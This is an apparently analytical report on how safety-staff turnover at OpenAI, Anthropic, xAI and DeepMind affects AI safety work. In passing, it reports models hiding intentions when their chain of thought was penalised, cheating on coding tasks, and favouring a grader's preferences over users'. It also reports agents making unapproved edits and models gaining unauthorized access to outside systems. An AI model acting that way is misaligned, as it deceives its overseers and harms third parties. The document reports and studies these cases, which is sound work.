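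The first evidence on risk ratings since October is reassuring. OpenAI has rated both GPT-6 Astra and the later GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework. On 1 December the UK AI Security Institute (2026) reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that both models had broken into its hardest simulated company network without help in every completed run. The test had no active defenders, the models' safeguards were off, and a setup error gave them extra starting access, but the institute still said the result supports OpenAI's rating.

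Outside checks on a safety team's judgement are rare, and here the team was right. But this case was comparatively easy, because there is little to dispute when a model succeeds every time, and a team that had lost its best judges could still get it right. Losing them would matter more with a model close to a threshold, where staff have to decide whether an attack failed because of a real limit in the model or a badly designed test.

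### Research by the colleagues who stayed

Superalignment's best-known paper, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), tested whether a weaker model could supervise the training of a stronger one. It had 12 authors, and at least seven had left OpenAI by August 2024: Burns, Izmailov, Kirchner, Aschenbrenner, Leike, Sutskever and Wu. Based on the research on inventors, the remaining authors would be expected to produce less starting about a year after the departures.

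Research output in the first few months was a poor measure of the departures' effect, because work already under way concealed the loss, as it did among the life scientists Azoulay and colleagues studied. In June 2024, weeks after the resignations, Leo Gao and colleagues published *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, on a method for finding interpretable features inside a model. Leike and Sutskever were co-authors.

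Later work goes against the prediction, at least for the two most visible researchers who stayed. Bowen Baker and Gao, who co-wrote the 2023 paper, published *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* in March 2025. They found that a weaker model could catch a stronger one cheating on programming tasks by reading its chain of thought, and that penalizing the stronger model for its bad thoughts could teach it to hide its intentions. This became one of the most influential results on monitorability. In November 2025 Gao and Baker published another substantial paper, on training models whose inner workings are easier to understand.

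Madry also co-wrote the March 2025 paper, which came out eight months after he stopped leading Preparedness. This is slight evidence that reassignment is the mildest kind of exit, though co-writing a paper doesn't show that he was still available to answer a successor's questions.

The research subject had changed somewhat. A weaker model still supervised a stronger one, but now by reading its reasoning, which was possible because OpenAI had begun to build models that reason at length in writing. The biotechnology firms that lost a star scientist also moved further into new fields, but the new kind of model may explain OpenAI's move better than the departures do.

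This evidence covers only the people who stayed and kept publishing, and leaves out any who stayed but gave up the subject. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many staff and how much computing power the company gave Baker and Gao, so their output may reflect extra resources. Poege and colleagues suggest this can happen when an employer wants collaborators to continue a project. Still, the papers rule out a collapse of alignment research at OpenAI after 2024.

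### Partners outside the company

The dismissed employees who wrote the letter feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or to restrict outside auditors. In mid-November, about six weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Our First Phase of Embedded Assessments* that METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire would place assessors inside the company. They publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

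This counts against the prediction that contacts depending on one person will lapse. OpenAI dismissed Korbak, METR's main technical contact, but its formal relationship with METR became closer. One reason may be that the relationship no longer depended on him by then. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had publicly promised on 12 September to give independent evaluators lasting, employee-like access, and withdrawing that promise just after the dismissal would have looked very bad. OpenAI has repeatedly denied abandoning its safety commitments, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

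Informal contact between OpenAI staff and METR is harder to see. If staff now hesitate to tell outsiders things that might later count as mishandling information, METR will still get its scheduled access but fewer early warnings. The researchers asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside organizations. Clear rules would protect this knowledge better than any individual contact could.

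Joint research with Apollo has also continued, apparently because many people are involved in the relationship. In September 2025 the two organizations published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a paper on training models not to pursue hidden goals. Balesni, who was then at Apollo, and Axel Højmark are among its authors. In July 2026 Højmark and colleagues published *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They took versions of OpenAI's model o3 from several stages of one training run and taught each that its grader wanted one thing while its users or developers wanted another. Later versions followed the grader's preference more often.

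That study appeared in the month Heidecke left, so most of the work must have been done under the old arrangement. The same is probably true of *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, which researchers from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published on 3 December. The paper explains mathematically why some traits spread during reinforcement learning, a method that trains models by rewarding them. Joint studies take many months, so if Balesni's dismissal in October stopped a project, the gap would appear in the publications of 2027. The cross-company agreement on monitorability is a better place to look for effects of his dismissal, because the letter describes him as its steward and says it needs extensive contact with outsiders.

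### Clusters, delays and founders

The fourth prediction, that a second senior exit does more harm if it soon follows the first, is nearly impossible to test at OpenAI. The company dissolved Superalignment when both its leads left in one week, and AGI Readiness when it lost one lead, so there was no recovery to time. The safety organization that Heidecke left is a better candidate because it still exists. Within three months it lost its head, by one account its separate Preparedness team, three researchers and the person who oversaw its system cards.

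In early October OpenAI was still reviewing 50 petabytes of records for unintended activity by its agents, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, according to Bot Mutiny. *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (The News International, 2026) reports that the company had notified more than 100 institutions. Two of the people who knew the first and best-known case had left, so they were not there to recognize similar patterns in the other cases.

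The three dismissals do not appear to have prompted Robinson's resignation. The resignation became public two days after news of the dismissals, but no connection has been reported, and the Atlantic essay announcing it would have taken longer than two days to write and edit.

The sequence at OpenAI looks like the predicted one of delays before failures, with late and missing system cards in 2024 and 2025 and serious incidents in 2026. But the dates do not support a causal link to most of the exits. The Wikimedia Foundation believes that OpenAI's agents were already making unapproved edits to its wikis and sending it unusual traffic by May 2026. Heidecke was still in charge then, and no one disputes that the Preparedness team was intact. The people who left in early 2026 worked on the company's mission and on product policy, and there is no sign that they were responsible for containing agents.

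In another incident, some time after the Hugging Face break-in, a monitoring system raised an alarm about a model in training, but nothing stopped the run automatically. According to 华尔街见闻, staff shut it down by hand two and a half hours later. OpenAI appears never to have had a fast procedure for stopping a run, so the delay does not seem to be a result of lost knowledge. In late September, the company published rules for halting a training run that gets out of control.

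The shelved launch of GPT-6.1 Astra is a delay of the kind the prediction describes. Constantin reported, in the article on Robinson's resignation, that OpenAI cancelled the launch on the eve of its developer conference at the end of September because the model had failed internal safety tests. The cancellation is weak evidence of lost knowledge, because someone designed or ran a test that caught a problem and someone senior accepted the result. It also happened days before the October departures, so it shows how the organization worked while Korbak, Wang, Balesni and Robinson were still there. In 2024 and 2025, the company mostly kept its launch dates and shortened the testing.

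**Leads and founding members.** The loss of Superalignment's founders fits the last prediction best, because nobody at OpenAI took up the team's programme in its original form, with a deadline and its own share of computing power. This is what one would expect from the early-employee study by Choi and colleagues. But OpenAI decided to end the programme, so the case is not evidence of how slowly a group recovers from losing its founders.

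The loss of two team heads did not, however, stop OpenAI from revising its Preparedness Framework. Madry's team wrote the first version in 2023, and OpenAI published a thorough revision in April 2025, after both Madry and Candela had moved on. 华尔街见闻 quotes Robinson as saying he led the drafting of the current version. Robinson has since left too, and the reasons for where each threshold lies may now survive only in the memory of a few colleagues.

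Organizations occasionally regain some lost knowledge when former staff return. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, joined the board of its foundation on 9 September 2026 and sits on the committee with final say over safety decisions. A board member cannot supervise tests day to day, but one with his experience can recognize a weak argument for releasing a model.

### Lost computing power and changed priorities

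Several things other than knowledge loss could have weakened safety work at OpenAI, and some of them would also drive people to leave. The best documented is a shortage of computing power. After resigning, Leike wrote that for months his team had been "sailing against the wind" and sometimes "struggling for compute", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). Later that May, Fortune cited people familiar with the team who said OpenAI had never delivered the 20 percent of computing power it promised.

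These shortages came before the resignations, so the loss of Leike's knowledge cannot have caused them, but Sutskever's loss of influence may have contributed. He lost his board seat in November 2023, after taking part in the brief removal of Altman. If his standing had protected the team's share of computing power, that protection would have weakened about six months before he resigned, which matches Leike's "past few months". This explanation is a guess based on the dates. Azoulay and colleagues could not separate this kind of effect from the loss of a star's ideas.

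Lawfare's article on the end of Superalignment gave a blunter explanation, that OpenAI seemed to be no longer taking catastrophic risk seriously. The evidence for a shift in priorities is strong for 2024 and 2025, and includes Leike's account, the week allowed for testing GPT-4o and the shorter testing times that followed. All of it is also consistent with a company that cared about safety but feared losing to its rivals, since that fear would shorten testing in much the same way.

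Changed priorities are a less convincing explanation for late 2026. Within a few weeks, OpenAI cancelled a launch, paused the training of its most advanced models and promised outside evaluators more access. Its priorities seem to have moved back towards safety after the Hugging Face incident, while experienced staff were leaving. This helps in measuring the effect of the departures, because if safety work gets worse while the company is giving it more time and attention, lost knowledge becomes a better explanation than changed priorities.

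### Fear among those who stayed

The October letter is mostly about fear. It argues that when conduct that was normal last month becomes grounds for sudden dismissal, the remaining staff have to guess what is allowed. Wang went further on social media, warning staff that anyone who raises concerns or works closely with outside safety groups could be next. All three researchers have an interest in this interpretation, and OpenAI rejects it. But staff who believe the researchers' account will be more careful about what they write down and whom they call, whether or not it is true.

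According to the letter, 394 OpenAI employees had signed the *Pacing the Frontier* petition before October. The petition asked the US government to support an international effort to slow down automated AI development. If far fewer employees sign a similar petition next year, that would suggest they are afraid to speak publicly about risk, although different wording could also make a petition less popular.

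Former employees' statements are better evidence for some periods than for others. Until May 2024, departing employees could lose their vested shares under OpenAI's exit documents if they refused to sign a promise not to criticize the company, as Vox revealed that month. OpenAI then dropped the provision. People who left earlier may have said less than they knew, so a rise in public criticism since then does not necessarily mean that conditions got worse.

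Fear also causes a problem similar to knowledge loss. If someone knows that a test is unreliable but is afraid to say so, a successor learns no more from them than from a colleague who has left. It needs a different remedy, because better documentation will not help people who are afraid of how the documents might be used.

### Which evidence can tell the explanations apart

Achiam suggested another explanation in a comment on the essay. He said Robinson's core criticism was right, and that safety practices that had worked a year earlier could no longer prevent serious accidents. On this view, even a team with no departures would have struggled, because the models had changed. Anthropic has admitted that a configuration error once switched off some of its safeguards, so accidents of this general kind are not limited to OpenAI, the company with the best-known departures.

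The explanations predict different things about which work suffers and when.

| Explanation | Work that suffers | When it starts | Evidence that would show it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lost knowledge | The leavers' own tasks, above all those that need judgement | After the exit, sooner where there was no handover | Who could do each task alone, before and after |
| Lost computing power | Large experiments, whoever runs them | When the allocation falls; ends soon after it rises | Computing power per team per month |
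| Changed priorities | Anything that slows a launch, including routine tests | Often before the exits | Days allowed for testing each model |
| Fear | Objections, bad news and frank talk with outsiders | At once, even among people who never worked with the leavers | Anonymous surveys; the number of concerns raised internally |
| Harder problems | Tests of the newest models | With each new model, also at companies that lost nobody | The same outside test applied to several companies |

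Most of the evidence in the last column is inside the company. The best public substitute is the timing of events, which for 2024 and 2025 favours computing power and priorities over lost knowledge as explanations. The complaints about resources and the rushed testing came first, the company still ran its standard tests when it had time, and the remaining researchers kept producing good work. Harder problems are the explanation that best fits the incidents of mid-2026, which began before that year's main departures and involved abilities that earlier models lacked.

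The October 2026 dismissals offer a better chance to detect lost knowledge because they were sudden, their date is public, and the letter lists the tasks each person held. Everyone who stayed on the safety team has since worked under the same managers, the same priorities and roughly the same fear, so comparing tasks within the team would remove most of the rival explanations. Safety cases lost a co-lead and the inquiry into OpenAI's agents lost its link to METR, while the cybersecurity tests lost no one, as far as is publicly known. If safety cases become vaguer or stop appearing over the next year while the cybersecurity tests stay as good as they were, lost knowledge is the most likely cause. If both get worse together, fear or pressure is more likely.

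Such a comparison would be imperfect for contact with outsiders, because fear would harm that work most and Korbak and Balesni also did it, so the two explanations predict the same result. Safety cases would allow a clearer comparison, because staff write them mainly for colleagues. The embedded assessors from METR and Apollo are best placed to make the comparison, since they can see drafts and ask who still understands them. They would need OpenAI's permission to publish some of their findings.

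## Departures at other labs and where the leavers went

Another way to look for the effect of departures is to compare OpenAI with labs that lose fewer people. If turnover were the main cause of weak safety work, labs that keep more of their staff should do clearly better. A proper test would need counts of the safety staff leaving each lab, but the published figures cover much larger groups.

### Retention at five companies

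The newest figures come from Zeki Data, a British company that used public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports how many people several labs hired for each one who left. SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm with a database of more than 650 million professionals, measured retention by checking whether people hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still at the company two years later, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*.

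| Company | Hires per departure | Hires of 2021 to early 2023 still there after two years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 22 (2025) | 80% |
| OpenAI | 5.7 (2025) | 67% |
| Meta | 3 (2025) | 64% |
| Google DeepMind | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 78% |
| xAI | None given | None given |

Neither set of figures has a separate count for safety staff. Zeki groups safety researchers with everyone else who builds or studies models, and it excludes managers and executives, so it might not count a head of safety who leaves.

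Hires per departure is also an awkward measure, because it rises when a lab hires faster, even if the same share of its staff leaves. Growth is hires minus departures, so a rough departure rate is

departures as a share of starting staff = g ÷ (r − 1)

where g is the year's growth in headcount and r is the number of hires per departure. Zeki puts average growth in research and engineering staff at 152 percent a year for Anthropic and 97 percent for OpenAI. That gives departures of about 7 percent a year at Anthropic and 21 percent at OpenAI. The growth rates are averages over several years and the ratios are for 2025, so these are only approximate, but the gap points the same way as SignalFire's. The same sum for DeepMind gives 27 percent. This is probably too high, because DeepMind made about 12 hires per departure in 2023 and is unlikely to be growing as fast now.

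Good retention only partly protects a small team from losing knowledge. Suppose only two people on a safety team can write a safety case. If they leave independently of each other, at the rates SignalFire found, the chance that both are still there after two years is 64 percent at Anthropic and 45 percent at OpenAI.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* reports that in November 2026 the investor Paul Kedrosky estimated the median Anthropic employee had been there about nine months. Growth alone would produce that figure, even if nobody had ever left. A workforce that grows by 152 percent a year doubles every nine months, so half of it would have arrived in the last nine months. Growth still causes some of the same trouble as turnover, because after a year at that rate the original staff would make up only 40 percent of the workforce and would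 have to teach the rest.

The only evidence on staff retention at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is a recruiter's opinion. In August 2026 the Thai news site RYT9 reported that the president of the recruitment firm Christian & Timbers had ranked xAI third among American technology companies whose staff are hardest to poach, behind Anthropic and OpenAI and ahead of DeepMind. The ranking accompanied research on engineers who install AI at client companies. It is hard to reconcile with what happened at xAI in early 2026.

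### Exits at Anthropic, xAI, DeepMind and Meta

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned in February 2026 with a public letter warning that "the world is in peril". He did not say exactly why he was leaving, but wrote that he had often seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. Anthropic told CNN that it was grateful for his research and that he had not been head of safety or in charge of its broader safeguards.

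CNN's report and Tech Brew's *One exit after another* name no successor, so it is unclear who inherited the team's unwritten knowledge or whether Sharma had time to pass it on. The team's later papers would be the best evidence of what it lost. Anthropic's wider safety reporting is easier to follow, and it continued, with a risk report dated February and another in August. Such reports probably draw on many teams, so they fit the prediction that repeated tasks continue after a senior person leaves, but they provide little information about Sharma's own research.

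Another Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned in the autumn and publicly criticized the company's safety practices. According to *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026), several colleagues who still worked there endorsed his concerns. The company loses less knowledge when staff can voice such concerns publicly without feeling they have to resign first. Because staff with concerns may stay, a low departure rate doesn't show that they are satisfied with the safety work.

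At xAI, the co-founders Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba left within about a day of each other in February 2026, bringing the departures to half the founders. At least five other employees announced their exits within a week. Musk said a reorganization to speed up growth had "unfortunately required parting ways with some people". Another co-founder, Ross Nordeen, later joined Anthropic, according to 新智元's *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026).

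Much less is public about xAI's safety staff. CNN reported in January that three members of the company's already small safety team had recently announced they were leaving. Around the same time, xAI's chatbot Grok produced sexual images of women and children without consent for weeks before the company stepped in. The safety departures may not explain this failure, because a lab with so few safety staff may never have had much safety knowledge to lose. The founders' exits in February came too late to explain the images.

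DeepMind's best-known recent leavers are scientists and model builders, none of them known mainly for safety work. In August 2026 it lost its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, and three other senior researchers to a new company. Two months earlier, Noam Shazeer, who co-led its Gemini models, had left for OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper for Anthropic. Meta's reported losses are similar. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* describes expensive recruits to its superintelligence group who soon left, some for OpenAI. These reports are weak evidence that safety staff stayed at either company, because reporters follow famous researchers and a safety specialist can leave without making the news.

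DeepMind's AlphaFold2 team broke up through both resignation and reassignment. AlphaFold2, a system for predicting the shapes of proteins, had 29 named authors, 13 of whom have since left. The Financial Times reported that DeepMind had also moved most of the original authors to other projects during the preceding year. Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, who had worked on AlphaFold with Jumper, followed him to Anthropic, so part of the team remains together at a competitor.

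### What METR found at the lab with the best retention

Anthropic has the best figures in both comparisons, and it has also let outsiders examine its safety arguments. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) assesses the company's claim that its models of July 2026 posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The three reviewers work at METR, the nonprofit evaluator that also investigated OpenAI's agents.

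Their best guess was that Anthropic was right. They put this down mainly to the limits of what the models could do, and less to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

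The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

METR has made related criticisms of another part of Anthropic's reporting, which covers the risk that AI will automate research and development. In May, METR (2026) found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion that this risk was very low. Six months later, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

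These are weaknesses in judging ambiguous evidence, the work most likely to suffer when experts leave, but they appeared at a company that had lost relatively few people. Either the work is so hard that even experienced staff can get it wrong, or Anthropic's growth has spread its experienced staff thinly. Testing the second explanation would require figures for the safety teams, which Anthropic would have to supply.

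Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the real internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. It found the fourth in August, while assembling material for METR, in a set of transcripts that the scan had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

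The fourth incident dates from January 2026, the month before Sharma resigned, so his departure cannot explain it. Better retention could not easily have prevented it either, because one outside partner had built all the tests involved and some of the relevant knowledge was never inside Anthropic. Having to prepare the records for an outside reader exposed the gap.

This does not show that Anthropic does worse than its rivals. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a critical commentary on the company, still credits it with a relatively strong, though inadequate, safety culture. A lab that let no evaluator read its internal reports would have no such findings against it. The comparison shows only that a lab's departure rate, whether low or high, is poor evidence of how good its safety work is.

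### Where safety staff went

Beth Barnes worked on alignment at OpenAI, then left and founded METR. Several years later, she was one of METR's three reviewers for an outside review that Anthropic received, and her work at OpenAI had helped prepare her to write it.

| Person | Left | Next work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paul Christiano | OpenAI, 2021 | Founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit where METR began; later headed safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute |
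| Jan Leike | OpenAI, 2024 | Leads alignment research at Anthropic |
| John Schulman | OpenAI, 2024 | Anthropic for about six months, then the startup Thinking Machines Lab |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI, 2024 | Founded the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of AI progress |
| Miles Brundage | OpenAI, 2024 | Founded a nonprofit that promotes independent audits of AI companies |
| Lilian Weng | OpenAI, 2024 | Co-founded Thinking Machines Lab; reportedly rejoined OpenAI in July 2026 |
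| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic, 2026 | Planned to study poetry |

Leike's departure is the clearest case of work moving with the person. He joined Anthropic within weeks of resigning and said he would continue the Superalignment mission there. In June 2025 he and Collin Burns, who had both worked on OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, co-wrote *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, which trains a model on its own labels instead of human ones. Meanwhile Bowen Baker and Leo Gao, who had stayed at OpenAI, turned to reading models' chains of thought. A group that had shared one programme was now following two lines of research at two labs. March's simulation suggests this split might help, because people who don't all learn from the same source keep more ideas in play. It may also have slowed both labs, as each had to replace collaborators.

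OpenAI has also hired safety staff from Apollo, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute. Weng's reported return might restore some of what OpenAI lost when she gave up its safety systems post. But Axios says her new subject is recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems that help to improve their successors, so she may not be available to her old team. Group moves also preserve working relationships, and the largest example is Anthropic, which seven former OpenAI employees founded in 2021 (Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*).

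### Loss to the lab and loss to the field

Most researchers and engineers who leave a big lab seem to stay in the industry. According to Nolan, 25 percent of those who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI. Safety staff may behave differently, since some leave in protest or prefer public work.

When a safety researcher moves to another lab or an evaluator, the first lab loses their judgement, their working partnerships, and their knowledge of its models and tests. The field keeps the judgement and the published research. The partnerships survive only if colleagues move together. The knowledge of the first lab's models is mostly wasted, because it is useful nowhere else and the leaver may not share it. After a career change like Sharma's, the field also loses the judgement, apart from what he had already published or taught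 to others.

The harm done when a researcher moves to another lab therefore depends on the task. For alignment research, it matters fairly little which lab employs the researcher, provided the results are published. For release decisions it matters a great deal, because an expert at Anthropic cannot read a draft safety case at OpenAI or object to it before a launch.

SignalFire found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, and that the ratio between DeepMind and Anthropic was almost 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favor (Fortune, 2025). Anthropic's youth and growth explain part of this imbalance. If safety specialists follow the same pattern, the field could keep nearly all its expertise while some of the labs that build the most capable models have too little of it. Evaluators and government institutes partly make up for this because one person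 there can examine several labs' models.

### What confidentiality prevents people from using

A researcher who changes employer normally has to leave code, documents and unpublished results behind and keep confidential facts secret, but takes their general skill with them. In safety work, the two kinds of knowledge are hard to separate. Suppose a researcher learns at one lab that a test for dangerous abilities gives falsely low scores when a model's answers are long. If the test is secret, they cannot tell a new employer about it. They will probably still watch for the fault when they design their own test, but they can only describe it to colleagues as a hunch because they cannot share the evidence.

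New employers have legal reasons not to ask hires what they learned at their previous lab. More than 400 former Apple employees work at OpenAI, and Apple is suing OpenAI, alleging that it used Apple's internal codenames to extract confidential information from job candidates. That dispute is about commercial secrets, but a lawyer who tells new staff to say nothing about their old employer is unlikely to make an exception for what they know about a faulty safety test.

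Evaluators with official access also face limits on what they can share. Anthropic gave METR extensive private data on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect secrets that might help its competitors move faster, which is a reasonable aim, and the published assessment lists which important evidence METR could and could not discuss. Even so, researchers at other labs can learn little from how METR reached its conclusions.

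The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that DeepMind had introduced tougher internal reviews and a six-month embargo for some strategically sensitive papers, and that researchers found it harder to publish work exposing weaknesses in its products. When a lab publishes less, more of what its researchers know is confidential, and the field keeps less of that knowledge when they leave.

Noncompete agreements, which temporarily bar people from joining a rival, can delay a leaver's move to another lab. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are based, voids most of them, but courts in England, where DeepMind has its headquarters, can enforce reasonable ones. A safety researcher who has to wait months to start a new job loses practice, and because the field changes quickly, some of their knowledge goes out of date before anyone else can use it.

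Labs could reduce this waste without revealing commercial secrets by publishing the faults they find in their own tests. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their models had escaped test environments and entered other organizations' systems. A former employee of either company who had known about the weakness earlier could not have warned the other company without permission.

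## AI models as a store of team knowledge

Most research on turnover comes from workplaces where a team's knowledge was in its members' heads, habits or files. AI models may be another place to keep it. A model that has learned from an experienced person's work might pass some of their know-how to a successor who never met them. At AI companies, models also do much of the work. This could make a departure less disruptive, or it could leave fewer people who understand the work well enough to take over from the person who left.

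### What support staff learned from a chat assistant

The best field evidence comes from customer support. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied 5,172 support staff, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions from small American businesses by chat. Between autumn 2020 and early 2021, many of the staff got an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-3. Its developers had trained it on past chats labelled by outcome, with extra weight on the best performers' chats. During a chat, it suggested replies and links to internal documents, which staff could ignore.

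Staff with the assistant solved 15 percent more problems per hour. The least skilled fifth gained 36 percent, while the most skilled fifth had no significant gain and the quality of their chats fell slightly. Staff with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as those with more than six months' experience who worked without it. This is a direct saving in an industry where, by one estimate, 60 percent of staff leave every year.

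"Generative AI at Work" suggests that an AI assistant for customer support staff passed on habits of the best staff, including some they could not have explained. The wording of the least and most skilled staff became more alike, which fits this explanation, but changes in what customers asked about could also have caused this.

Technical failures sometimes cut off the assistant for minutes or hours, making it possible to check whether staff had learned from it or only relied on it. During these outages, staff finished chats 15 to 25 percent faster than before they got the assistant. The gain was small after one month of use and clear after three. It appeared among staff who had followed the assistant's suggestions closely from the start, but not among those who had often ignored them. Outages were rare, so the estimates are noisy, and they measure only how fast staff finished chats, not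 whether they solved the problem.

*Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a more limited benefit from a later field experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba. AI help improved how staff interacted with customers but did not help them solve more of the customers' problems, and it disrupted the work of top performers. A model may pass on a good manner with customers more easily than the ability to diagnose their problems.

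A safety team would find it hard to build such an assistant. The support study covers 3 million chats, and it was soon clear after each chat whether the advice had worked. A safety team may have run only a few dozen full rounds of tests, with far less feedback. The support assistant also gave no suggestions on topics where it had too little training data, and a safety specialist's rarest and most valuable judgements are about such topics.

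### How much of the work Claude does at Anthropic

金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026) reports from Anthropic's amended stock market filing that the company's model Claude wrote more than 90 percent of contributions to its codebase in September 2026. In the third quarter, each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024.

These figures measure only the amount of code, leaving out the decisions behind it. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argues that a large increase in code does not necessarily bring an equally large increase in research, though some colleagues disagree. If a researcher spends half their time on work other than coding, and that work gets no faster, even instant coding can at most double their output.

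The second set covers research and development as a whole. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of this work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Led" means roughly that Claude did most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes the method:

1. Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents.
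2. It grouped them into 542 categories at several levels of detail.
3. Claude studied how people did the tasks and how much AI contributed.
4. Separate Claude raters placed the work on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

Claude did none of the work fully autonomously, but was at least a collaborator in more than 90 percent of it. The raters were copies of the model they were rating. The sample also came from written records, so it probably missed unrecorded work, such as a conversation in which a senior researcher talks a colleague out of a bad experiment. Staff surveys are not clearly better. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it found that a staff survey on model use provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions.

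METR's assessment that autumn suggests people still matter a lot. According to Globaia's summary, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed roughly 80 percent of the speedup to AI. But the gain came mainly from AI helping researchers, and AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model.

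Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 coding sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. People typically made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. Claude did more work per instruction when the person knew more about the subject. A company that loses an expert may therefore also get less work from its AI agents.

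This advantage may be shrinking. In another internal experiment, Anthropic compared Claude's choice of next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real projects. Claude matched the human's judgement 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent by April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

### Instruction files, logs and searchable records

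A general-purpose model lacks a company's own knowledge, so the company has to supply it. An instruction file is a text that an agent reads before starting a task, such as a warning that a certain test breaks when answers run long. A log records what people and agents did, step by step. A searchable archive lets an agent look up old messages and results. The evaluation specialist's successor could have found a warning about the low score in any of these, if the specialist had mentioned the time limit to an agent while working.

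The main attraction of storing team knowledge in AI models is that nobody has to write a manual. *Hivemind* (2026) describes a design in which each person's agent keeps a memory of decisions and the reasons for them, and colleagues' agents can query it. The paper claims only that this captures "tacit-knowledge residues", the traces of tacit knowledge that appear when someone works with an AI system. It says the system cannot capture physical skill or knowledge that a group holds collectively.

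*Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts* (2025) tested whether an agent could collect unwritten knowledge by questioning employees in simulated companies to piece together the description of a data table. The agent recovered 94.9 percent of the information, often without reaching the employee who had been its source. This is encouraging for a team whose expert has left, but only if the expert had told other people. The experiment also tested facts that somebody could easily have written down, which are less tacit than an expert's sense that a transcript looks odd.

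Research on whole teams is also at an early stage. *Organizational Memory for Agentic Business Process Execution* (2026) describes a shared store of procedures for agents, with people controlling what goes into it, but tests it only as a proof of concept. It does not show what happens when a member of a real team leaves. A company could find out by asking newcomers to repeat a leaver's last evaluation and giving half of them the leaver's agent records.

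Models already do well at work when the files are complete. In the benchmark CORE-Bench, a model receives the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that success rose from roughly 20 percent in 2024 to nearly the maximum fifteen months later. An agent could probably rerun a former team member's tests from tidy files.

The files would still lack anything that nobody had noticed, like the impurity in Fogbank. But an agent can rerun a test hundreds of times, changing one detail each time, which people rarely have time to do. This might reveal which detail mattered, even if the person who left never knew.

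### What supervisors may stop learning

The nuclear weapons designers said they had learned judgement by making predictions that could prove wrong. Someone who only approves an agent's work makes fewer such predictions, and may also find the work hard to check. *Ironies of Generative AI* (2024), which draws on more than 30 years of research on automation, warns that people who supervise a system without enough support can be overwhelmed by the effort of interpreting its output and spotting errors.

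Suppose a junior member has to work through 60 puzzling test results to become a good judge of them, and gets 20 a year. Learning then takes three years, and if a quarter of the staff leave every year, 42 percent of juniors stay that long. If agents settle three quarters of the cases and the junior learns nothing from approving their answers, learning takes 12 years and only 3 percent stay long enough. If approving a case teaches half as much as working through it, learning takes just under five years and 25 percent stay. But if the agents let the team examine four times as many results, the junior again works through 20 a year and learns as quickly as before. Much therefore depends on whether a company uses agents to do more safety work or to do the same work with less human effort.

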